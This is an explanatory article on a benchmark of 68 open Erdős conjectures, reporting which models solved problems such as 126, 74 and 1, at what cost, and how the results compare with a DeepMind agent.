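Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

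GPT-6 Astra's two solutions were to problems 126 and 74. Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that there are at least about log n such primes, and Erdős asked whether the number must grow faster than that. GPT-6 Astra proved that it must, and its best lower bound is a constant times √n. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks in which every finite part can be split into two groups, with no links inside either group, after removing very few links. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that colouring such a network so that linked points have different colours could still take infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colours are enough when the number of links to remove grows slowly enough as the parts get larger.

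The model also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, during the same run. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution because it cost $405 at GPT-6 Astra's actual prices. They had measured the run's cost using a cheaper model's prices, since OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Problem 1 is about sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different sum. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his "first serious problem".

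In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 again and solved two more conjectures, bringing its total to five. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The model solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, but it completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without solving any of them.

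GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and DeepMind's agent 2.5 per cent, but GPT-6 Astra's problems were far harder. Both tests include problem 138, for example, but DeepMind's agent proved only a variant of it, whereas Bloom's test requires the main prize result, which GPT-6 Astra did not prove.

The test does not show which of the two systems from May was better. AlphaProof Nexus was not among the five models tested, and OpenAI described the model behind its disproof only as an internal model. The requirement to use Lean could also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because a model that found the unit distance construction but reached its spending limit while formalizing the number theory would have scored zero for it.

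According to Adamczewski and Bloom's page for the test, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 initially unsolved problems by 29 October, including many in OpenAI's October release. The page counts every solution regardless of who found it or what it cost, so the 17 are not any one model's score. None of the models tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so they could not have learned the new solutions in training. Later models might, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing those only on the conjectures still open when their training data ended.
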